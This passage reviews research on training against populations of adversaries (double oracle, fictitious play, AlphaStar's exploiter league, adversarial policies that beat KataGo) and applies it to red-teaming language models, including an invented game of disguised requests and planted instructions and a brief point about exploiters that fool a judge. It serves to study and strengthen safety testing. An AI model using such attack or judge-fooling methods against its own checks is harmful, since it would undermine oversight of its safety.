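With only rock and paper saved, paper beats rock and draws with itself, so the equilibrium is to play paper every time. Scissors beats paper, so the method adds it to the set. The equilibrium is then an equal mixture of all three moves. Against that mixture, each move wins a third of the time, draws a third and loses a third, for an average score of zero. No move beats the mixture, so the method stops.

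The double oracle method's first three moves are the same as when each player switches to the best response to the other's latest choice. At the fourth step, the switching player goes back to rock and repeats the cycle, while the double oracle method still has all three moves and can mix them.

The table also shows that adding opponents may not help if the population is still incomplete. With two of the three moves saved, the equilibrium is as exploitable as it was with one, because it ignores rock. Exploitability falls only when the last move is added.

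Fictitious play improves more gradually. Its first response to rock is also paper, but its next opponent is an equal mix of rock and paper, and the best response to that is paper again. If it breaks ties by switching to a different move, it adds rock once, paper twice, scissors three times and then rock three times. After *n* additions, a best response to their average gains 1/*n* points per round. With two moves saved, fictitious play is therefore half as exploitable as the double oracle method. With twelve saved, it still loses a twelfth of a point per round to a best response, while the double oracle method can't be exploited after saving three. Lanctot and colleagues point out that fictitious play doesn't take into account how good its saved strategies are, so it can adjust their proportions only by producing the same responses again.

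They also see a weakness in the double oracle method. A strategy trained against an equilibrium never practises against opponents that the equilibrium leaves out, so it may play badly against them. As a compromise, they give every saved strategy a minimum share of the training games. In Leduc poker, the setting that produced the least exploitable players guarantees each strategy a share of 0.4/11, or 3.6%, when there are ten saved strategies plus the one in training.

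In that game, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a neural-network version of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and fictitious play eventually became less exploitable. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because it trains its strategies specifically to find flaws in others. If the same holds for safety testing, fictitious play would be better for training the target and PSRO for training the adversary.

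In a second experiment, Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents depend on their training partners. They repeated the same training with different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map of a laser tag game, these pairs scored 34% fewer points than pairs that had trained together, and on the largest map they scored 72% fewer. A faster version of PSRO that trains a fixed number of strategies in parallel cut these losses to 6% and 15%. On the largest map, the loss was 25% with three levels of strategies, 16% with five and 15% with ten, so most of the benefit came from the first few levels. In two other games, where agents hardly needed to react to each other, there was almost no loss even without PSRO.

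### How large a population has to be

Training for rock-paper-scissors requires opponents that cover every strategy, which would be infeasible in a game with billions of them. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that real games require far fewer opponents, because in the spinning-top shape they propose, there are few rock-paper-scissors cycles among the best players.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, dynamite, that beats the other three. A learner keeps a small population of moves and repeatedly replaces the oldest with one that beats the population on average. To make the test hard, it always picks the weakest such move. If the population is just rock, the learner picks paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never picks dynamite. A population of two also cycles. If it contains rock and paper, with rock the older, the learner replaces rock with a second paper, and then picks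 scissors to beat both. But if the population contains rock, paper and scissors, none of those three moves beats it on average, so the learner has to pick dynamite.

Czarnecki and colleagues ran this kind of test on real games. For each game they sampled about 1,000 players. Most were search programs that looked different distances ahead, and some were programs that tried to lose. They sorted the players into layers by finding an equilibrium, removing the players it used, and repeating this with the rest. The layers were small at the top and bottom and largest in the middle. In the learning test, small populations went in cycles in every game. Populations above a critical size, which differed between games, almost always reached the best players.

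They also prove a version of this result for games with layers, where every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. In these games, a learner is sure to reach the top if each new player beats the whole population and the population is at least as large as the layer it has to escape. The population must be as large as the widest layer if the learner starts below it, but can be smaller if the learner starts above it, and the number needed keeps falling as the learner climbs. Learning from human examples before self-play can therefore reduce the number of opponents needed.

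The widest layers can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their proof uses players that encode an identity number in their opening stones, read the opponent's number, and then win or resign according to a prearranged table. The table can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one giant cycle. Nobody would play this way, but the proof shows that a population cannot cover every cycle in Go and has to rely on starting at a skill level above most of them.

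The theory gives no practical way to choose a population size, because finding the width of the widest layer would require searching the whole game. The evidence for the shape also depends on which players the researchers sampled, and search programs with different settings may not represent the strategies a learning system would find.

Some games do not have this shape. In the "disc game", a mathematical relative of rock-paper-scissors, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. In Blotto, where each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields, the layers get larger as players improve, because stronger play requires mixing more strategies. A target could face a problem more like Blotto than Go if its defences against one kind of attack weaken its defences against another. It would then need more adversaries as it improved, not fewer.

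### Several adversaries for one robot

Robot control is a closer comparison with safety testing, because the two sides have different jobs. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), the target controls a simulated robot while a single adversary pushes the robot at points the researchers chose, such as its feet. The two sides take turns learning, and each is frozen while the other learns.

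Pinto and colleagues trained 50 targets on each of five tasks. In tests without any pushing, the best target trained with an adversary scored 5,444 on a running robot called Half-Cheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best one trained without an adversary. On a two-legged walker, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. Scores on the other three tasks were about equal. The targets trained with an adversary also coped better with changes in the robot's mass or the ground's friction, and they did better again when Pinto and colleagues froze the targets and trained new adversaries against them. These results show that training with one adversary is better than training with none, but not how much protection a single adversary fails to provide.

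In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue that training against one adversary can leave a large gap in robustness. They imagine a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. Adding random noise to the wind does not help much, because gusts that change direction at every moment roughly cancel out. The robot needs to face steady wind from the north in some attempts and from the south in others, without knowing which to expect. Two adversaries can provide this, and if the robot gets too used to one, the other gets a higher reward for pushing it the opposite way.

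The experiments used three simulated robots. Each adversary could add its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's strength. At the start of each attempt, the program picked one adversary at random, and the other adversaries learned nothing from that attempt. The adversaries started from different random settings but got no reward for being different from each other. Total practice was the same in every condition, so when there were three adversaries, each got about a third as much as a single adversary did.

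The table shows average scores over ten training runs on eight tests in which friction varied across the robot's body. The researchers did not use these tests for training or tuning. The last column shows scores for a robot trained without an adversary but with random changes to its mass and friction.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
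| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against the best population gave higher scores than training against a single adversary, by 75% on Hopper, 13% on Half-Cheetah and 2% on Ant. The Hopper result is strong, but the Ant result is too small to mean much, and five adversaries did no better than one on Ant. On a separate set of tests used for tuning, training against one adversary gave a slightly lower Hopper score than training against none (1,094 compared with 1,182), while training against three raised it to 2,039.

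Random physics did slightly better than the populations on Hopper and clearly better on Ant, so a target can gain a lot from varied conditions without any adversary. It did much worse on Half-Cheetah, where the robot learned to run well on slippery ground but became worse in all other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues picked a better range of friction values, random physics produced the most robust Half-Cheetah too. However, this method requires someone to know which conditions to vary and by how much.

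Vinitsky and colleagues also had Hopper-style matches between runs, in which each target faced adversaries that had trained with a different target.

A target trained with one adversary scored well against that adversary and very badly against adversaries from other runs. Its score at the end of training would not have revealed this weakness. Targets trained with three adversaries held up against nearly all the adversaries from other runs. However, each of those results is an average over three adversaries, so a good result could still include one effective attacker and two weak ones.

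On Hopper, adding adversaries raised scores on the held-out tests only up to three. With more than three, in trials with up to eleven, scores roughly declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary was getting too little practice, but they did not test this separately. They also do not know why their single adversary helped less than Pinto's, but they guess that Pinto and colleagues chose the points of attack well. If so, human knowledge of the robot's weak spots partly substituted for a population of adversaries.

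Later research supports the view that training against a single adversary is fragile. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites findings that Pinto's method can be unstable even in very simple control problems. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the target and push so hard that training becomes unstable. Training against a population could still be unstable, since all of its members could get too strong.

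### What a population costs

Keeping old opponents takes little compute because they no longer need training. Most of the compute goes to producing new ones, since each round of PSRO includes a full run of reinforcement learning. A strategy that starts from scratch also has to relearn the basics before it can find weaknesses.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, started each new football team from the previous one, which saved a lot of computation but led the teams to play in similar styles. To restore some variety, Song and colleagues gave different teams different rewards. Developers who start every new adversary from the same language model could run into the same problem and end up with many adversaries that use only a few kinds of attack.

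The table of results also grows with each saved model. Ten saved adversaries and ten saved targets make 100 pairings, which take 10,000 attempts at 100 attempts each. Adding one more model to each side adds 21 pairings, or 2,100 attempts. Memory can also limit the number of adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped at eleven because their machines ran out of memory, even though the networks that control simulated robots are tiny compared with language models.

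The double oracle method also loses its guarantee when it relies on reinforcement learning. In rock-paper-scissors, the method stops when no move beats the current mixture, and checking all three moves confirms this. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so a new adversary may fail to beat the mixture even though a winning attack exists, as in the chess experiments of Timbers and colleagues.

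Researchers have started applying these methods to language models. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites a framework that treats attacks on language models as a game of this kind. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models generate the new strategies as readable program code. That could make it easier to see whether two members of a population really differ, which is hard to tell from neural network weights. But code for playing a game is very different from an attack on a chatbot, and the measured gains from populations described here come from games and simulated robots.

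### When the two sides have different jobs

Much of the theory on populations, like the theory on cycles, assumes a symmetric game. For example, Zhang and colleagues present their general framework for self-play using one population that all players share, but an adversary and a target need separate populations.

The double oracle method still works in that case. Suppose the adversary in the invented game of disguised requests and planted instructions starts with only disguised requests, and the target with only a guard against them.

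| Adversary's saved attacks | Target's saved defences | Success rate at equilibrium among them | What the best responses add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Guard against disguise | 10% | Planting |
| Disguise, planting | Guard against disguise | 50% | Guard against planting |
| Disguise, planting | Both guards | 34% | Nothing |

The method ends at the true equilibrium, an attack success rate of 34%, but the rates along the way are misleading in both directions. At 10%, the target looks safer than it is because the adversary's population is incomplete. At 50%, the target looks less safe than it could be because its own population is now missing a strategy. The success rate therefore depends on how complete each population is, and a developer who adds defences faster than attacks will tend to see a rate that is too low.

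The results on population size are harder to apply to safety testing. Czarnecki and colleagues make an uneven game symmetric by having each player take both roles in turn. In safety testing, each player would be an adversary paired with a target, and one pair would beat another if its attacks succeeded more often than the other pair's. This suits a single model that learns both roles, as in the self-play of Liu and colleagues. With separate models, however, a pair can become stronger overall because its target improves, even if its adversary does not.

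The experiment by Vinitsky and colleagues similarly leaves open whether an adversary that gets a third of the practice becomes as strong as one that gets all of it. It had one target and several adversaries, and its main tests measured only the target. The targets trained with three adversaries may have resisted unfamiliar adversaries partly because those adversaries, with a third of the practice, were weaker than the lone adversaries in the other condition. These targets also scored better under changed friction, which shows that they had become more robust but does not measure how strong their adversaries were.

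## What did league training in StarCraft add?

Vinitsky and colleagues trained adversaries that all had the same goal and kept learning until the end of the run. The members of a league have different training goals, and some periodically restart their training. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. In the game, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Each picks one of three races, which have different units. Many strategies beat one another in cycles, so a program that prepares for only one kind of opponent is easy to beat.

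In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network for each race to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. Every member of the league started as a copy of one of these networks and improved through reinforcement learning.

### Main agents and exploiters

The league trained twelve agents at once. Three were the main agents DeepMind wanted to strengthen, one for each race. The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent, and by the end there were almost 900 of these copies.

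| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), and saved players that they can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | Current main agents, or earlier versions if those are too strong | All saved players |
| **When they save a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
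| **When they return to the imitation-trained network** | Never | After every save | After a quarter of saves, at random |

Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, so a main exploiter had at most 22 hours to find a winning strategy before it had to start again. The main agents had trained for 44 days by the end of the run, so a main exploiter never had more than about 2% of their final training time.

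An exploiter could be useful without being good at StarCraft in general. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about the system, compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing their flaws. An exploiter needed only one strategy that beat the main agent, even if that strategy lost to everyone else. Once it found one, a saved copy kept that strategy in the league, while the exploiter started again and might find a different one.

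### Favouring the hardest opponents

The equal sampling of fictitious play wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats. AlphaStar's league instead used prioritised sampling, in which the learner's win rate *x* against each saved player determines how often they meet:

chance of picking an opponent = f(*x* against that opponent) / (sum of f(*x*) over all candidates).

The league used two versions of f. The default, f(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, favours opponents that usually win, and more strongly when *p* is larger. The alternative, f(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), favours evenly matched opponents. The chances with three candidates are as follows.

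| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Equal sampling | Hardest first, *p* = 1 | Hardest first, *p* = 2 | Evenly matched first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

The default rule matters most when a single exploiter has found a rare weakness. Suppose a main agent beats 99 saved players 90% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. Equal sampling would give that exploiter 1% of the games, so it would have little effect on the main agent's training. Prioritised sampling gives it 8% with *p* = 1 and 45% with *p* = 2.

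Main exploiters have the opposite problem, so they use the rule that favours evenly matched opponents. Just after a restart, an exploiter may lose nearly every game against the current main agents and learn little. To guard against this disengagement, an exploiter with a win rate below 20% plays half its games against earlier versions of the main agents.

### What the ablations show

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in shorter runs with one race and one map. They rated the main agent from each run against a fixed set of opponents, including 17 "validation" agents that had learned particular human strategies. They also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, the expected result when two leagues play each other using their equilibrium mixes of members.

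| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| League exploiters added as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding exploiters gave the league strong members and also made the main agent stronger. The total gain of 284 points is a smaller advantage than the same gain would be in chess, because the paper's Elo formula uses powers of e instead of 10. By that formula, the agent from the full league should beat the one trained without exploiters about 67% of the time.

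A second set of runs, without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives the main agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All saved players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Saved players, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
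| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against the latest version gave almost the highest rating, but the agent forgot how to beat some of its predecessors. Adding prioritised games against saved players prevented this without lowering the rating.

These results support using specialised adversaries, but they don't isolate the effect of restarting them, because no run compared exploiters that restart with exploiters that keep learning. Adding exploiters also increased the number of learning agents, and no run tested a league with the same number of extra main agents instead.

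A table of results between saved players of one race gives better evidence that exploiters were specialists. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents improved fairly steadily, while exploiters beat some opponents and lost to others in ways a single rating could not describe.

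### Results against people

AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft's official online service, with limits on how fast it could act. The imitation-trained networks ranked above 84% of human players. After 27 days of league training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.5%, and after 44 days it ranked above 99.8% and reached Grandmaster level, the highest tier, with all three races. The final agents won 61 of their 90 games.

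Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for the full 44 days. Three quarters of the 384 chips trained exploiters.

Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people could play it repeatedly. Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they could not study its habits and plan around them.

### Exploiters that stopped finding weaknesses

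The main exploiters' performance fell as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, and note that the main agents also beat a growing share of the validation agents. But the exploiters' performance would also fall if the main agents still had weaknesses that the exploiters could no longer find within a day.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They also point to published recordings of AlphaStar's games, in which Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the "cannon rush", an early attack that uses defensive towers as weapons. One of the validation agents used to test AlphaStar had learned a cannon rush, so testing against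 a known strategy did not ensure that AlphaStar could withstand a skilled human using it.

Exploiters fell behind sooner when computing power was limited. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the league rebuilt at Tencent for one race and one map. In total, the system learned from about a thirtieth as many steps per second as AlphaStar. Giving exploiters as many steps as AlphaStar's had would have taken over ten days per attempt. The paper reports that with shorter attempts, exploiters "can hardly catch up" with the main agent, and that the problem got worse over time. In several runs, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

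Han and colleagues think AlphaStar's exploiters could recover from a restart because their starting point was strong. Tencent's own imitation-trained network was weaker, so each restart put an exploiter further behind. A restarted adversary is therefore useful only if it has time to learn a winning strategy from its starting point.

### Giving exploiters a better start

Han and colleagues changed the restart rule. They started each exploiter's attempt from a saved predecessor that beat the current main agent between 20% and 50% of the time, preferring the one closest to 50%. If no predecessor qualified, the exploiter started from an imitation-trained network. They also started some exploiters from networks trained further on human games with a particular unit or strategy.

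These exploiters stayed competitive for 57 days. At the end, the main agent won most of its games against every saved player except a few of the newest exploiters. It also won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players.

In week-long comparisons, main agents trained with the new exploiters were clearly stronger than those trained in the copy of AlphaStar's league. But the exploiters could easily catch up with the main agent early in training, so they mostly restarted as before. The comparison is therefore better evidence for varying the exploiters' starting points than for letting them continue. Han and colleagues also tried always continuing from the strongest predecessor. When attempts were too short, this filled the league with similar exploiters and disrupted the main agent's training.

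Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, also reduced the amount of training needed, by training several main agents and branching new agents off existing ones. Each agent played the equivalent of 30 years of StarCraft, compared with 200 for AlphaStar, and the final system beat each of two top professionals 2–0. But according to Huang and colleagues, it acted much faster than a human can.

Huang and colleagues directed most of their exploiters' attempts toward particular strategies. Half of the attempts started from the imitation-trained network and aimed at a strategy that the main agent carried out poorly. Another 30% started from a copy of the latest main agent and refined one of its most successful strategies, and the remaining 20% worked as in AlphaStar. This helped the exploiters find strategies they would otherwise have missed. On six unusual sequences of buildings and units, exploiters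 trained with AlphaStar's reward never got the last step right. With the new training, they got it right 50% to 80% of the time after completing the earlier steps.

After ten days of training with equal resources, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every saved player from both leagues.

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Win rate against the most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |

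One opponent beat the rebuilt AlphaStar almost every time, which its average result didn't show. The new method also trained agents to predict what their opponents were doing, so the exploiters don't account for the whole difference. But directed exploiters also helped in shorter runs without this prediction training.

The final agent then played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could study recordings between games to look for weaknesses. Its win rate started high but fell as they learned. It finished with 32 wins and 28 losses, and none of the three found a strategy that beat it consistently.

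### Using the target's own judgement

An exploiter that learns only from wins and losses has to finish a game before it gets any feedback. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, add feedback after every move by using the frozen target's estimate of its own prospects:

exploiter's reward = game's reward − αγ × (target's estimate of its prospects after the move).

Here α sets the weight of the target's estimate, and γ slightly discounts the future. The exploiter therefore gets more reward for moves that leave the target with a low estimate of its own position.

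One test of a new method for training exploiters used the sword-fighting game For Honor, with one main agent and one exploiter. The exploiter started from random settings each time, while the main agent kept learning. An exploiter succeeded when it beat the current main agent in 85% of duels. In 100 hours, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters, compared with 13 for ordinary exploiters, which learned only from wins and losses. In shorter runs, the new method produced 11 in the first 24 hours, so successes became much rarer as the main agent improved. The best main agent trained with the new method beat the best one trained with ordinary exploiters in 80% of duels.

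The weakness of this approach is that the target's estimates may be wrong. In a Connect 4 test against an opponent that looked only three moves ahead, a learner that relied entirely on the opponent's estimates failed, while one that combined them with the game's result learned well. Relying too heavily on the estimates could be a particular problem in safety testing, where the most serious weaknesses may be those where the target wrongly estimates that it is safe.

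### A high rating and a 94% failure rate

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared league training with simpler methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. The researchers froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives separate results for agents that played on the left and right of the screen.

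| Training method | Elo rating (left / right) | New exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training produced an agent rated about 600 points above the one from simple co-training, but a new exploiter beat both almost every time. Human players could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

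The league had seemed to be working. At one stage, the main exploiter on the right beat every earlier version of the left main agent, while the current version of that agent beat nearly all the agents on the right. But the main agent had learned to beat only the exploiters it met, and not those that further training could produce. The result may not apply to AlphaStar, which had far more computing power and started from human games. Still, AlphaStar's main exploiters had less than a day for each attempt, so their failure to beat the main agent is weaker evidence of safety than the failure of an exploiter trained until it stops improving.

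### What a tester of language models may lack

Restarting adversaries is the easiest part of the league to copy, because the rest of the method depends on conditions that are harder to reproduce. A developer can save an adversary that has found a weakness, reset the working copy to the original language model and search again.

Every game in AlphaStar's league had a definite result, which provided the reward, showed when an exploiter had succeeded and determined how often the main agent would meet it again. For language models, a judge usually decides the result, so an exploiter that only fools the judge would enter the league. Prioritised sampling would then keep choosing it, because the target could not improve its score against it by behaving more safely. Checking each exploiter's successes with a different judge before adding it to the league would reduce this risk.

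Human games mattered even more than exploiters. In the short runs, an agent trained without human data had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1,540 for reinforcement learning with full use of human data. A language-model adversary has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. But developers may not have a comparably large record of skilled attacks, and an adversary that starts weak could struggle after each restart, as Tencent's exploiters did.

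StarCraft also has fixed rules and a fixed list of units, although an agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Researchers could summarise a strategy by the first 20 things a player builds and tell an exploiter to try it. There is no such complete list of attacks on language models, and a new tool or source of documents can allow attacks that were not possible during training. AlphaStar also faced little change. When the game's publisher replaced some of the maps a few weeks before the online test, AlphaStar played only on the four it already knew.

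Finally, exploiters and main agents in StarCraft play the same game, so an exploiter can start as a copy of its target and inherit all its skill. A language model attacker can do the same if one model learns both to attack and to defend, as in Liu and colleagues' self-play. If a developer trains separate models, a copy of the target may resist attacks well without being able to write them.

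## Can a model that trained against strong opponents still lose to a new adversary?

The highest-rated agent in the Street Fighter II league lost 94% of its matches to a new exploiter. Human players could beat that agent too, so it may have lost because it lacked skill. Researchers have run the same test on stronger agents, including a Go program that plays far better than any human. They freeze the agent and train a new adversary solely to beat it.

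### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The targets had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents, the usual precaution against forgetting. The new adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and could observe the target's actions but not its weights.

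The blocker that trained alongside the runner stopped it 47% of the time, while the new adversary stopped it 86% of the time without ever standing up. The adversary lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over before they touched. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

To find out how the adversary was winning, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner, which instead saw a blocker in a typical starting position. The blinded runner lost more often to the normal blocker (78% of the time) but beat the adversary in 99% of games, so the adversary's earlier wins had depended on the runner seeing it.

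Adversaries did less well in sumo wrestling, because a wrestler that falls over loses. One humanoid target fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle a kneeling adversary, but against two other targets the adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents. Four-legged targets, called ants, were even harder to exploit. Gleave and colleagues think this is because a wrestler observes fewer joint positions when its opponent is an ant than when it is a humanoid.

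They then retrained the runner against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The retrained runner forgot how to get past a normal blocker, but a second runner, retrained against both the adversary and normal blockers, mostly avoided this problem. New adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. These new adversaries had to trip the runners up to win, so retraining had removed one weakness but left another.

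### A Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program at the time, learned from about 57 million games against itself. For each move, a neural network suggests options and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead. The strength of the search depends on how many positions it examines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) could run KataGo's network on any position, but their adversary had no access to its weights.

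The adversary started from random weights and played frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the fully trained KataGo, so training began with weak early checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started winning. Later stages also gave KataGo more search.

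The first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, by tricking it into ending the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against ending the game early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat the original program:

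| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The second adversary builds a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. In five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after examining a billion positions.

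Amateurs beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. The results form a cycle that links a very strong player to a very weak one. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, in which cycles become rarer as skill rises, would not lead a developer to look for an opponent this weak.

Two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top bot on a public Go server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

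### Three attempts at a repair

The ring attack seemed easy to fix because humans can learn to avoid it in minutes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each.

The first repair came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but adversaries that trained further against the repaired versions won again. One of them also exploited a new weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a way that revived a dead group.

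For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the target and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the target played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might evaluate small groups correctly but fail on large rings.

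The table shows the results for new or further-trained adversaries. The last column includes the cost of any earlier adversary from which they started.

| Repaired target | Positions target examines per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 (two-stone attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
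| Attack positions, December 2023 (ring attack) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from an early starting point | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day). Most of its adversary's compute had gone into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting that attack to the transformer took about 410 more GPU-days. Without any adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the transformer and convolutional designs. Tseng and colleagues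 report that this hybrid is more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

With convolution ruled out as the cause, they suspect self-play. If both players misjudge large rings in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake. The repaired targets also seem to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. Nearly all the successful adversaries used the ring attack, with rings whose size and shape differed in ways that matter little to a human.

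The nine-round experiment is the closest of the three to co-training, and its checkpoint matrix showed the pattern of an arms race. With a modest amount of search, each target beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, and adversaries generally did better against older targets. Yet the final target still lost to new attacks.

The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds also stalled and did poorly against their targets. The ninth adversary beat all of those targets, so the earlier failures did not show that the targets had become robust. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. Another adversary, which started as a copy of KataGo, made no progress in 50 million training steps, perhaps because it inherited the target's blind spots along with its skill.

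### Later tests in other games

Research since 2024 has mostly confirmed that training against opponents makes agents more robust, but not fully robust. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis covering the same kind of fighting-game test, agents trained only as a single player were even easier to exploit than nearly all those trained against opponents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies to settings with more than two parties and reports that neither simple retraining nor existing defences stopped its attack.

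*Learning to Contest* (2026) measured how much a selfish newcomer could take from agents that were supposed to share fairly. On a scale where 1 is a fair outcome and 6 means no protection, agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, while agents trained against one fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24. But when competition for the resource was high, a crude opponent that claimed the resource every time took more than the newly trained adversary did. A new adversary can therefore miss even a simple strategy, so testers should try simple strategies as well.

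Results within a league can also be a poor guide to how an agent will do against outsiders. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared training methods for a card game. The method that did best against all four outside opponents, two of them language models, came near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. Its agents had played more often against fixed, varied opponents. But none of the outside opponents had been trained to exploit other agents, so the result is more about unfamiliar opponents than hostile ones.

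### Attacks that adapt to a language model's defences

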